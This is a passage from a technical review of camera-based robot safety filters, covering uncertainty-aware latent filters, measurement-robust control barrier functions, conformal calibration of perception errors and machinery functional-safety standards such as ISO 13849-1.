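Fine-tuning the encoder, which means adjusting it during filter training, reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. It could also make the filter too cautious. In a simulated driving task with R3M, violations fell by about a third, but the share of runs that reached the goal dropped from 86% to 32%. For latent filters, fine-tuning also changes the latent state, so the existing transition model can't be used until it is retrained.

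A good failure classifier didn't guarantee a good filter either. The patch version of DINOv2 produced some of the best classifiers on three tasks, but in the comparison of fine-tuned encoders it never produced the filter with the fewest violations.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Gaps in the training data can make a filter either too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a simulated car that only drove straight or turned left, the filter wrongly labelled states unsafe if avoiding a crash required a right turn. Missing examples of failure are more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of the two forbidden areas. The world model predicted that a car in that area would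 jump to a safe position outside it. A filter relying on this prediction would let the car drive in.

They solve this by treating a prediction as a failure if the model has too little relevant training data to make it reliably. They train several small networks, five for the real arm, to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to be similar where training data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce.

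Each network predicts a probability distribution, *f_k*, instead of a single outcome. The disagreement is

u = H(average of the f_k) − average of H(f_k),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict that a block will slide somewhere between 0 and 2 cm, the two terms are equal and *u* is zero. The outcome is uncertain, but the networks agree about the uncertainty. If each network confidently predicts a different distance, the combined distribution is much wider than the individual ones, and *u* is large.

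The filter adds *u* to the latent state and replaces the failure score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε is the highest disagreement allowed. The score becomes negative if the image shows a failure or if the prediction is too unfamiliar. The value function then works as before, so the filter also steers away from states that would inevitably lead into unfamiliar territory. In practice, the value network receives only *z*, and *u* affects it through this score.

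#### Setting the threshold

Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, which uses results on held-out data to choose a threshold that holds with a stated probability. For the real arm, they held out 30 recordings, calculated the disagreement at every step, and took the 90th percentile within each recording. The threshold was the 28th smallest of these 30 values.

With at least 90% probability, no more than a tenth of the steps in a new recording from the same source will then exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but not missed hazards, because the calibration data contains no unfamiliar situations and the method doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar hazard will produce a high *u*.

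#### Results in simulation and on the arm

In a simulated task, the arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested policies trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation. They also tested a harder version with varied block sizes, weights and friction. Each cell gives the percentage of failed runs, followed by the percentage left unfinished:

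| Policy and task | No filter | Earlier latent filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, standard | 41 / 1 | 30 / 1 | 20 / 8 |
| Imitation, standard | 44 / 4 | 51 / 7 | 15 / 28 |
| Reinforcement learning, harder | 52 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 22 / 14 |
| Imitation, harder | 58 / 25 | 62 / 20 | 31 / 31 |

The new filter had the fewest failures in every row. The earlier one made the imitation policies slightly less safe, probably because its overrides led to states that the world model predicted badly. The new filter also intervened more and had more unfinished runs. With the reinforcement-learning policy on the standard task, it changed 38% of commands, compared with 7% for the earlier filter.

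Separating disagreement from ordinary randomness also mattered. A version of the filter without this separation failed about as often on that task (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished.

The real arm played Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without knocking it down. The team trained the new filter on 720 recordings: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. They then replayed 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 41 replays (82%) with the earlier filter and 4 (8%) with the new one. The earlier filter had a stricter value threshold, so its higher collapse rate wasn't due to a lenient setting.

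This is a large effect on hardware, and much stronger evidence than a difference between two groups of ten. But all 50 trials replayed known failures, so they don't measure how often the filter would interrupt a safe move. They also all used the same tower arrangement. Seo and colleagues say the model can't reliably protect a tower with a completely different arrangement, although it can detect that the arrangement is unfamiliar.

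The robot stops and asks for help when even the filter's own safest action would produce too much disagreement. In demonstrations, the filter kept working after the target block changed colour and stopped the arm when the scene looked very different from the training images. Stopping is reasonable for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but it may not be for an arm holding a bag that has already tipped over or for a robot in the middle of a step.

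### Would disagreement have caught the M&M bag?

Seo and colleagues didn't report a test like the M&M one, and there is good reason to doubt that their filter would pass it. The networks receive only the latent state and the action. If the encoder maps an M&M bag and a Skittles bag to nearly the same latent state, the input will be familiar and the networks will probably agree, all predicting that the bag will move like a Skittles bag. An encoder that generalises well across appearances could therefore make this error harder to detect.

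The outcome might differ with the encoder used for Jenga, which the team trained on the robot's own recordings. That encoder might give the M&M bag an unusual latent state, which would make the arm stop. But the stop would be a response to the bag's appearance, not its stiffness, so a heavier filling in an identical red bag would still look familiar. The disagreement might rise once the arm starts lifting and the bag bends unusually, but by then a spill could be unavoidable.

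The harder block task, in which weight and friction vary, is the closest available evidence on whether the new filter can handle objects it has never encountered. The filter roughly halved failures there. But if the training recordings included the same variation, the result shows only that the filter can handle a harder task.

Seo and colleagues note that a prediction can be wrong even when the filter classifies the situation as familiar. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a related limit. If the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent state, the filter makes the same decision for both.

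More recordings from the real robot won't help a filter avoid a hazard that the robot's sensors don't detect. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) includes a simulation of a vehicle on a hot plate. To an ordinary camera, the vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves the plate. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where no damage was visible. With an infrared camera added, the filter drove the vehicle off before it overheated.

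A more direct way to catch the M&M bag is to compare each prediction with what happens next. *When World Models Lie* (2026) does this by measuring the difference between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the new image. The filter uses recent errors to set a range of plausible latent states, then takes the lowest safety value in that range. The quadruped filter of Lin and colleagues similarly detects a slippery floor from the robot's unexpected movement.

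With a stiff bag, the first few centimetres of the lift could make the filter more cautious about the rest. This works only if a noticeable error appears while the spill is still avoidable. The safety values still come from a model of a Skittles bag, so the filter might intervene earlier but choose a poor correction. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) addresses that problem during training by adding disturbances to the world model's predictions, so that the filter learns to tolerate errors. This should help if the real difference between bags is no larger than the disturbances used in training.

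The Jenga results are therefore strong evidence that the uncertainty-aware filter deals well with missing examples in a known task. The objection based on the M&M bags remains, so anyone who wants to use such a filter with a new kind of object still needs to test it with that object.

### Changing the rule without retraining

A household robot may also need new rules after training. The filters described so far have a fixed definition of failure, so a new rule requires a new classifier and value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure at run time with an image of the outcome to avoid.

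The filter scores the current scene by its similarity to the failure image. Comparing latent states directly didn't work well, because two images can be alike in ways unrelated to the rule. The team therefore trained another network to convert latent states into representations whose similarity reflects how close the objects are to their positions in the failure image. During training, the team treated randomly chosen recorded images as failures, so the filter learned to avoid many different outcomes.

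The team tested the adjustable filter on a Franka arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The world model used 1,300 recordings, 300 of which also had position labels. In 30 replayed sweeps towards forbidden areas, the chocolates were closer to those areas than permitted less than 2% of the time. When the team chose a forbidden area between two areas that had their own fixed filters, only the adjustable filter recognised it.

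The user can also adjust how cautious the filter is by changing the similarity threshold, without retraining. But the method has only been shown to work with failure images like those in the world model's training data, and it needs detailed labels. Some failure images are easy to collect in advance, such as chocolates in the wrong corner, but others, such as a broken glass, require causing the failure or finding a convincing substitute.

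### The cost of recording failures

The candy-bag dataset required 150 deliberate spills, and the Jenga dataset included 90 failures. After many of these recordings, someone had to clean up the spill or rebuild the tower, and people had to label the candy-bag images. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could take over the labelling, which would save time but could introduce errors into the definition of failure.

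It is still unclear how many failures a filter needs, but Seo and colleagues got encouraging results with a simulated car. They started with 1,000 expert recordings that never entered the unsafe set, then added different numbers of random drives, some of which did enter it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Random drives added | Earlier latent filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
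|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

Ten random drives made a big difference, and treating unfamiliar predictions as failures helped most when data was scarce. But the car's state has only three variables, so these numbers shouldn't be used to plan data collection for soft bags. In the simulated block task, a filter trained only on successful runs reduced failures from 41% to 28%, while the uncertainty-aware filter trained on both successes and failures reduced them to 20%.

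Mixing simulation and recordings can also reduce the burden of collecting data on the real robot. Li trained the humanoid's filter in simulation and then fine-tuned it on 157 real trajectories. Staging can make some dangerous movements harmless. Sealing the candy bag prevented spills, but it also meant that the data contained no images of one.

The approach is therefore easiest to justify when failures do little damage and can be reversed. No laboratory can collect 150 recordings of a robot injuring a pedestrian. Soft dummies could stand in for people in some tests, but the filter would then be learning from an imperfect imitation of reality, as it would in a simulator.

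Another option is to protect the robot while it learns. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) pairs a learning policy, called the student, with a controller based on a physical model, called the teacher. The student controls the robot inside a region set well within the safety limits. When the robot reaches the edge of that region, the teacher takes over and steers it back. The gap between the region and the safety limits allows for computing and motor delays.

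The teacher recalculates its response from the latest sensor readings each time it takes over. The student also learns from the teacher's corrections, and training gives more weight to those made when the robot is close to its limits. The recordings near those limits therefore show the robot recovering rather than failing.

On a real four-legged robot, Mao and colleagues compared this approach with a policy trained in simulation with varied friction and delays. Only the version with the teacher kept the robot within its safety limits. The policy trained in simulation failed to do so both when used directly and when it continued learning on the robot. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, they switched the teacher off, and the student kept the robot safe by itself. With the teacher available, the robot also withstood kicks, sideways pushes and a load of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back, but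 these were demonstrations, not repeated trials with a reported failure rate.

The method takes only five minutes of learning, but it depends on information that the candy-bag task lacks. The teacher needs a measured state, such as body height and speed, and safety limits written as linear inequalities. Its guarantee also requires a bound on the error in its physical model, although a separate mechanism is meant to detect and correct cases where the error exceeds that bound. Nobody has a physical model accurate enough to build such a teacher for an open bag seen through a camera.

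## The case for guarantees built on a bounded perception error

A theorem covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test, whereas trials cover only the situations that someone set up. On this view, engineers should use their time on the robot to test the assumptions, because the theorem already establishes that the robot stays safe if they hold. The main assumption for the teacher controller of Mao and colleagues concerns its physical model. When a filter relies on a camera, the crucial assumption is a bound on the perception error, the difference between the perceived state and the true one.

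### A speed limit that allows for error

Suppose a robot drives at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d* and must stay at least d_min away from it. With h = d − d_min and α(h) = α·h, where α is now a constant, the CBF condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − d_min).

If α is 1/s, *d* is 1.0 m and d_min is 0.3 m, the robot may drive at up to 0.70 m/s. The limit shrinks in proportion to *d* − d_min, so the robot slows down and never gets closer than d_min.

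But the robot has only an estimate d̂, which may be wrong by up to ε in either direction. The obstacle could be as close as d̂ − ε, so the filter uses

v ≤ α(d̂ − ε − d_min).

With an estimated distance of 1.0 m and the 0.15 m range error from the stopping example, the limit falls to 0.55 m/s. Any speed within this limit is also within the original limit at the true distance, as long as the error stays within ε.

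The drawback is that the robot stops early. It halts when its distance estimate reaches 0.45 m, though the true distance may be anywhere from 0.30 m to 0.60 m. Stopping early is harmless in a lobby but could make a narrow doorway impassable.

An ε measured while the robot stands still would be too small, because the 0.2 s delay from the stopping example adds 0.11 m of error at 0.55 m/s.

### The general condition

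Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended this reasoning to robots with more complicated motion. Write A(x) for ∇h(x)·f₀(x), the rate at which *h* changes without any command, and B(x) for ∇h(x)·g(x), the effect of the command on that rate. The ordinary CBF condition is then

A(x) + B(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

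The filter can evaluate the left-hand side only at the estimated state x̂. Suppose that A, B and α(h) change by at most L_A, L_B and L_α per unit of change in the state. If the true state lies within ε of the estimate, the left-hand side at the true state is lower by at most (L_A + L_α + L_B‖u‖)ε. The measurement-robust CBF keeps that much in reserve:

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ (L_A + L_α + L_B‖u‖)·ε.

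In the driving example, A is zero and B is constant, so L_A and L_B are both zero. L_α equals α, and the condition reduces to the speed limit above. The term containing ‖u‖ matters when the effect of a command depends on the uncertain state. It makes the condition harder to satisfy with large commands, even when the robot needs one to get out of danger.

If ε is too large, there may be no command that leaves enough margin. Engineers often deal with this by letting the filter violate the constraint at a penalty, so that it always returns a command. As Dean and colleagues acknowledge, the filter is then no longer guaranteed to enforce safety.

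They also work out how much error the filter can tolerate at each state, and from this how much training data the perception network needs there. Their simplified model of the error is

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√n,

where *n* is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the state *x*, and *L* and σ are constants. Four times as many nearby examples would halve the second term but leave the first unchanged. Training data should therefore be densest where the filter can tolerate the least error.

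The theorem needs a bound on perception error at every state, but ordinary machine learning mostly studies average error. A network with an average error of 2 cm can still be off by a metre in front of a glass door.

The team tested the method on a simulated Segway, using a camera model trained on 800 images. The robust filter kept the Segway within its safety limits, while an ordinary CBF filter did not. The robust filter's central assumption was an error of at most 0.2, and its run stayed safe even though the largest error slightly exceeded that bound, at 0.201.

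### Two tests on hardware

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a real Segway. They drove it at 1 m/s towards a wall of boxes, and the filter had to stop it from passing the 2 m mark. A tracking camera estimated the Segway's position. They compared these estimates with those of a motion-capture system, which tracks a robot very accurately using fixed cameras, and set ε to 0.4 m.

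With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit while the real Segway went past it. An engineer with only the camera's estimates would have counted this run as a success. With the robust filter, both the estimated and the true position stayed within the limit. The comparison covers one simple scenario, so it demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often 0.4 m would be enough elsewhere.

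A fixed bound must allow for the worst surface and lighting, which makes the robot too cautious in all other conditions. Cosner, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision*, tried to learn the uncertainty from the images instead. Stereo vision calculates distance from how far an object shifts between two images. With three evenly spaced cameras, the shift from left to right should equal the sum of the shifts from left to centre and from centre to right. If they differ, at least one measurement is wrong.

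A network learned which kinds of image regions produce such disagreements. Its training requires no measurements of true distance, so it can keep learning while the robot walks.

The team had a four-legged robot walk at 0.2 m/s towards a tree, a backpack, a chair and a glass window while staying at least 0.33 m away from each. With the ordinary filter, the robot failed all four tests because the cameras overestimated the distance at some point and it walked into the obstacle. With uncertainty learned in advance, it stayed safe but stopped too early. With continued learning, it came closer and generally stayed safe, apart from small violations that it then corrected. In front of the window, it was still too cautious and walked backwards.

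Even small violations show that the guarantee didn't hold, since the theorem allows none. It requires the learned error distribution to match the real one exactly, and the team left a guarantee for the learned version to future work. The check also can't detect an error that all three cameras share.

### What a proof must assume about images

A fixed ε is a crude description of a perception network's error, which usually depends on where the robot is and what it sees. A perception contract is more flexible because it specifies a set of allowed outputs for each true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes the two conditions a contract must meet. The network's real outputs must always fall within the set (conformance), and the robot must stay safe for every output in the set (correctness).

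In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) started from the requirement that the controller behave correctly and calculated the largest perception errors it could tolerate. They did this for a simulated lane-keeping car and a simulated farm robot, and confirmed the limits with program-analysis software. The network's outputs fell within those limits more than 90% of the time in some conditions, but much less often in others.

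They didn't try to prove conformance, because nobody knows exactly how an image depends on lighting, road surface and many other influences. The mathematics therefore covers the controller, while the claim about the camera remains empirical.

Miao and colleagues show what can happen when that claim is wrong. Their method estimates which states could have produced the network's output and acts as if the most dangerous one were the true state. It prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 simulated driving scenarios where perception errors had led to one. The average completion time in those 33 increased by only 2.8%. They attribute the other 12 violations to failures of conformance.

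Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested a similar idea on a real quadcopter landing on a pad. Their network converts each estimate of the pad's position into an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. The ellipsoid missed the true position in under 0.2% of test cases. The quadcopter landed safely with the ellipsoids but not without them. However, the camera located the pad from a printed marker, which is far easier than recognising a person or a chair. The guarantee also covers only the mix of states and estimates in the training data, and a controller that reacts to the ellipsoids may produce a different mix.

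Other researchers try to verify the whole controller, from image to motor command. Verification software can start with a set of possible states, calculate every state the robot could reach at the next step, and repeat this to check whether any is unsafe. The camera is again the obstacle because, as *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out, no interpretable equation turns a physical state into an image. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a model that the software can analyse.

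Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use an image generator that takes the robot's state and ten numbers representing variations such as lighting and texture. Their proof assumes that, for every real image, the generator can produce one within a fixed distance. They checked this by searching for the closest generated image to each test image and averaging the squared errors. The average was small, but the proof requires a bound on the largest error.

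Their guarantee is also partly statistical. They sampled 2,000 starting states and verified each one separately. If all 2,000 pass, their formula gives 95% confidence that a new starting state has at least a 97% chance of being safe. The method works for a limited number of steps and on small greyscale images, which are 8 × 16 pixels in the driving tasks and 64 × 64 for a drone. An 8 × 16 image is detailed enough to show a lane but probably not a cable on the floor.

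The generator in *Action-Guided Reachability* uses only the physical state, which makes the calculation easier but assumes that a place always looks the same from the same position. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, model image variations as geometric changes instead of independent changes to each pixel. This is more realistic for a shifted viewpoint, but not for a reflection. All of these models still need to be checked against real images.

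### Turning past errors into a margin

Engineers can use a theorem to account for the perception error bound ε, but most methods require them to determine its value separately. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) avoids part of this problem with a robust CBF that can be designed without knowing the size of the error, but tests it only in simulation.

The simplest way to bound the perception error is to measure many errors and use the largest, but this doesn't show how likely the next error is to be larger. Conformal prediction derives that probability by ranking the errors.

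Suppose an engineer has 19 calibration errors and is about to observe a 20th. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same source and their order carries no information, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the largest. The new error therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the others, so using the largest of the 19 as the margin gives at least 95% coverage.

More generally, with *N* calibration errors and a permitted failure probability *p*, the margin is the *k*-th smallest error, where

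k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − p)⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up. The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors. It also needs little data. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tuned warning systems for driving and robotic grasping with about 1/p examples of dangerous situations, so about 20 are enough for a 5% miss rate.

The resulting margin can feed directly into a safety filter. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses conformal prediction to calibrate the obstacle regions, which an optimisation-based controller then avoids. The uncertainty-aware latent filter of Seo and colleagues also uses this kind of ranking, but to limit false alarms.

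The guarantee depends on the calibration errors being exchangeable with the errors the robot makes in deployment. Consecutive video frames contain nearly the same errors, so 1,000 frames from one corridor may be little help in estimating the errors in the next. A robot that has to work in new rooms needs calibration data from many rooms.

### Perceive with Confidence

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrated a perception system in this way and tested it on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. A pre-trained network used depth-camera data to draw boxes around chairs. The team wanted to enlarge the boxes enough that, in at least 85% of new rooms, they would contain every visible chair wherever the robot stood.

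The difficulty is closed-loop distribution shift. Suppose an engineer calculates a safety margin from perception errors recorded while a robot follows its usual paths around some chairs. Once the filter uses that margin, the robot keeps further from the chairs and sees them from new angles. The errors may be larger from those angles, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Dixit and colleagues solved this by giving each room a single score, the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain all visible chairs wherever the robot is in the room. The score doesn't depend on the robot's path, and the error along any route a planner chooses can't exceed the worst error in the room.

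They calculated this score for 400 simulated rooms. Simple ranking would set the margin at the 341st smallest score, which gives 85% coverage on average across possible calibration sets. The team wanted to be 99% confident that their particular set would give at least 85% coverage, so they raised the margin to roughly the 357th smallest score.

The resulting margin was 0.73 m on each side of every box. A comparison method, which calibrated on the error averaged over positions as well as rooms, gave 0.02 m. The network was evidently accurate from most positions and badly wrong from a few.

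In the driving example, a margin of 0.73 m gives a speed limit of 1.0 − 0.73 − 0.3 = −0.03 m/s, so the robot must stop. With a margin of 0.02 m, it could drive at 0.68 m/s.

The real robot could still move because it combined several views. If every enlarged box contains the chair, the region where they overlap contains it too. The robot treats only that overlap as occupied, and the overlap shrinks quickly as the robot moves around. Combining the boxes this way is valid because the guarantee covers all positions in a room at once. If each image had a separate 85% guarantee, the chance of at least one error could grow with every new view.

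The planner stays out of areas that the robot hasn't seen, and it has a safety filter of its own.

The team tested both methods in 30 real layouts of an 8 m by 8 m room, using chairs that were not in the calibration data. Some layouts hid the goal or left only a narrow path.

| Measure | Calibrated on the worst error in each room | Calibrated on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Margin used on the robot | 0.73 m | 0.02 m |
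| Simulated rooms with a collision | 0% | 14% |
| Simulated rooms where the robot mistook part of a chair for free space | 0% | 54% |
| Real layouts without a collision | 27 of 30 (90%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The comparison method mistook part of a chair for free space in every real layout. Both methods used the same network, planner and robot, so the failure is strong evidence that calibrating on average error isn't enough. The larger margin didn't make successful routes much longer.

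Another simulated test shows that changing the planner can make a calibration less reliable. When the planner put ten times more weight on the remaining distance, the share of rooms with a missed obstacle rose from 54% to 64% for the comparison method and from 0% to 2% for the worst-case method, which was still far below the permitted 15%. However, the comparison method's collision rate fell from 14% to 2%, so judging its perception by collisions alone would have wrongly shown an improvement.

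Better perception can reduce the margin, but fine-tuning the network takes rooms that could be used for calibration. When the team used 200 rooms for fine-tuning and 200 for calibration, the margin was 0.64 m and the simulated robot reached its goal in 94% of tests. With 300 rooms for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%.

### How far the 85% guarantee reaches

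The guarantee applies to new rooms from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover the 30 real layouts. The calibration rooms were simulated and contained one to five chairs, while the real layouts contained four to eight. The team used detailed models of real furniture to keep the network's performance similar, but more chairs mean more opportunities for a large error.

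The hardware results don't establish 85% by themselves either. A robot that was safe in only 80% of layouts would still have about a 12% chance of completing at least 27 of 30 without a collision. The real layouts weren't a random sample from the calibration distribution, so the theorem doesn't supply the figure for them, and the claim that the robot is safe in 85% of real rooms depends on the trials.

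"Every position" is also an approximation, because the team checked 2,000 sampled positions in each room and gave the planner the same set. This is sensible, but a large error could occur between sampled positions.

Users could also easily misread the 85%, which refers to rooms, not journeys. A household robot works in the same few rooms, and if one of them is among the other 15%, the robot may make the same mistake there every day. Luo and colleagues discuss a similar problem with fleets. A conformal guarantee limits the chance of failure in each case, but failures can still occur together. This matters to a company with thousands of vehicles, though it may matter little to a driver who rarely faces danger. Luo and colleagues found that failures were not highly correlated in two driving datasets.

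A collision with a chair in 15% of rooms might be acceptable for a slow robot in a laboratory. Around people, the guarantee would have to cover a much larger share of rooms, which takes more data. To guarantee 99% of rooms with the same 99% confidence, the team would need at least 459 calibration rooms. With exactly 459, the margin would be the largest error in any of them, so a single bad view of a chair could set the margin the robot uses in every room.

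### People who move and conditions that change

Dixit and colleagues assume that obstacles don't move. The driving example shows how much this matters. If a person walks towards the robot at speed *w*, the gap closes at v + w, and the limit becomes

v ≤ α(d̂ − ε − d_min) − w.

With the original ε of 0.15 m and a person approaching at 1 m/s, the limit is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.45 m/s. It can do this only if the space behind it is clear. The guarantee also needs a bound on how people will move.

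Conformal prediction can supply an error margin from recorded movements, but *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that recordings of people among other people don't show how they respond to a robot. Its method plans a route, simulates how people would react to it, and recalibrates the margin from those reactions. The planner then uses the new margin, and the cycle repeats. In simulated crowds, this gave a good balance between efficiency and consideration for pedestrians, but the calibration depends on how accurately the simulation models people's reactions.

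*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that recalibration can also invalidate its own guarantee, because new margins change how the robots behave and therefore change the distribution of errors. It proposes correcting for the shift between the old and new errors. Dixit and colleagues avoided the same closed-loop problem by taking the worst error over all positions, but this is harder to do with people because there is no fixed set of possible reactions to check.

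*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) argues that ordinary conformal guarantees for planning collapse once the surroundings differ from those in the training data. The authors use a generative model to produce data for the new conditions, then apply robust conformal prediction to allow for errors in that model. They tested the method in a simulator of moving agents.

A robust guarantee allows for a limited change in conditions. If the change alters the probability of any event by at most 10 percentage points, a margin calibrated for 95% coverage still gives at least 85%. But someone has to justify that 10-point limit, and there may be no data for estimating it in a building the robot has never entered.

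A more modest approach limits how different the new environment may be. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) transfers a calibration to an unseen environment using data from environments that look similar. The calibration covers errors in predicting the robot's movement, not in locating obstacles. The M&M bags show that similar appearance doesn't guarantee similar movement.

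Even in a single building, the calibration can go out of date. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a failure detector for a two-armed robot, warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave all shift the data. Its guarantees therefore don't strictly hold in deployment, and long-term use may require recalibration. A camera knocked slightly out of alignment could suddenly make ε too small, and the filter would keep using the old value until someone remeasured the error.

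## The case for independent protection and functional-safety standards

A filter with an out-of-date error bound keeps running as usual, so machinery-safety engineers want another component to protect people when the filter fails. That component must have a precisely specified task and a known, very low rate of dangerous hardware failures. Its developers must have followed a set procedure for preventing design errors, and it must not depend on the equipment it supervises. A typical example is a safety laser scanner that stops the motors when anything comes within a set distance.

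DGUV is the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, and its test bodies certify machines. Its *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) tells manufacturers to prefer conventional technology wherever it can do the job. According to the principles, AI systems are no substitute for classical protective devices, and an AI system that assists an operator doesn't count as a safety function. The safety-related parts of the control system must take priority over everything else, including any AI.

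A learned filter is still useful because it can slow the robot early or steer it around people, so the scanner seldom has to act. Automatic emergency braking in cars has a similar supporting role, since the driver remains responsible.

DGUV says its preference for conventional technology reflects the current state of the art and may have to change. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS is developing AI person detection for industry, but it concluded in a 2026 white paper that technical and legislative problems keep AI out of safety-critical settings.

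### What a safety function must specify

The main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls is ISO 13849-1. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists what designers must specify for each safety function, including the event that triggers it, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the behaviour if power fails and the conditions for restarting. "Avoid hurting people" is too vague to qualify, and even "Stop all movement within 0.7 s when an object enters this zone" is incomplete because it doesn't cover power failure or restarting.

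With these details, an engineer can calculate how large the zone must be. The robot in the stopping example drives at 1 m/s, needs 0.2 s to react and brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops 0.7 s after the scanner detects someone, having travelled 0.45 m. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed that machinery standards usually assume, covers 1.12 m in that time. With 0.15 m added for range error, the zone must extend at least 1.72 m. The standards also add an allowance for an outstretched arm.

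At 0.25 m/s, the same calculation gives a zone of about 0.74 m. By detecting a person at 4 m and slowing the robot, a learned filter can therefore keep the robot working where the scanner would otherwise have stopped it. But the smaller zone is safe only if the robot is moving slowly, so the speed measurement has to be part of a safety function too.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

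Standards express the reliability of a safety function as a performance level (PL), from a to e, or a safety integrity level (SIL). Each level corresponds to a range for the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
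| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

A safety function at the upper limit for level d, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, fails about once in 114 years of continuous use. In a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night, that is almost nine failures a year. A dangerous failure removes protection, but it injures someone only if they need that protection before anyone notices the fault.

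Engineers calculate these rates from failure data for the parts, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and the arrangement of the circuits, because demonstrating them on robots would take millions of hours. Many safety functions use two channels, such as two processors that can each stop the motors. If one channel fails, the other still works, and fault detection then puts the machine into a safe state.

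To reach a given safety level, designers must achieve a low calculated failure rate and also deal with common-cause failures, in which one event disables both channels, and systematic failures, which come from errors in specification, implementation or later changes. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires a plan for preventing systematic failures and gives detailed rules for developing software. However, DGUV notes that the standard has no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

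### When the hardware works and the network still misses someone

The hourly rates concern hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks or a sensor that loses power. A network can overlook a crouching person even when the computer running it works perfectly. A second processor running the same network would make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs would reveal no fault. Every robot using that network could also make that mistake in the same situation. Running a person detector on level d hardware therefore doesn't bring the detection up to level d.

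A separate road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without any fault because the specification or the performance of a sensor or algorithm was inadequate. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such hazards, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. They then improve the system or restrict its use, and test it in known dangerous scenarios and unfamiliar ones. The standard sets no table of hourly failure rates to meet, so the developer has to define and justify an acceptable remaining risk.

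UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must cover but doesn't prescribe specific tests or a pass mark. A safety case for a camera-based filter would have to include, for example, an argument that its test images represent the places where the robot will work.

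ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by how it is used and how well engineers can verify it. It separates AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI outside it that affects safety only indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. A learned filter that provides the only protection belongs to the first group and needs much stronger evidence than one backed up by a scanner, which belongs to the second. The report also separates AI that existing safety standards can cover from AI that needs additional methods and AI for which no adequate methods are known.

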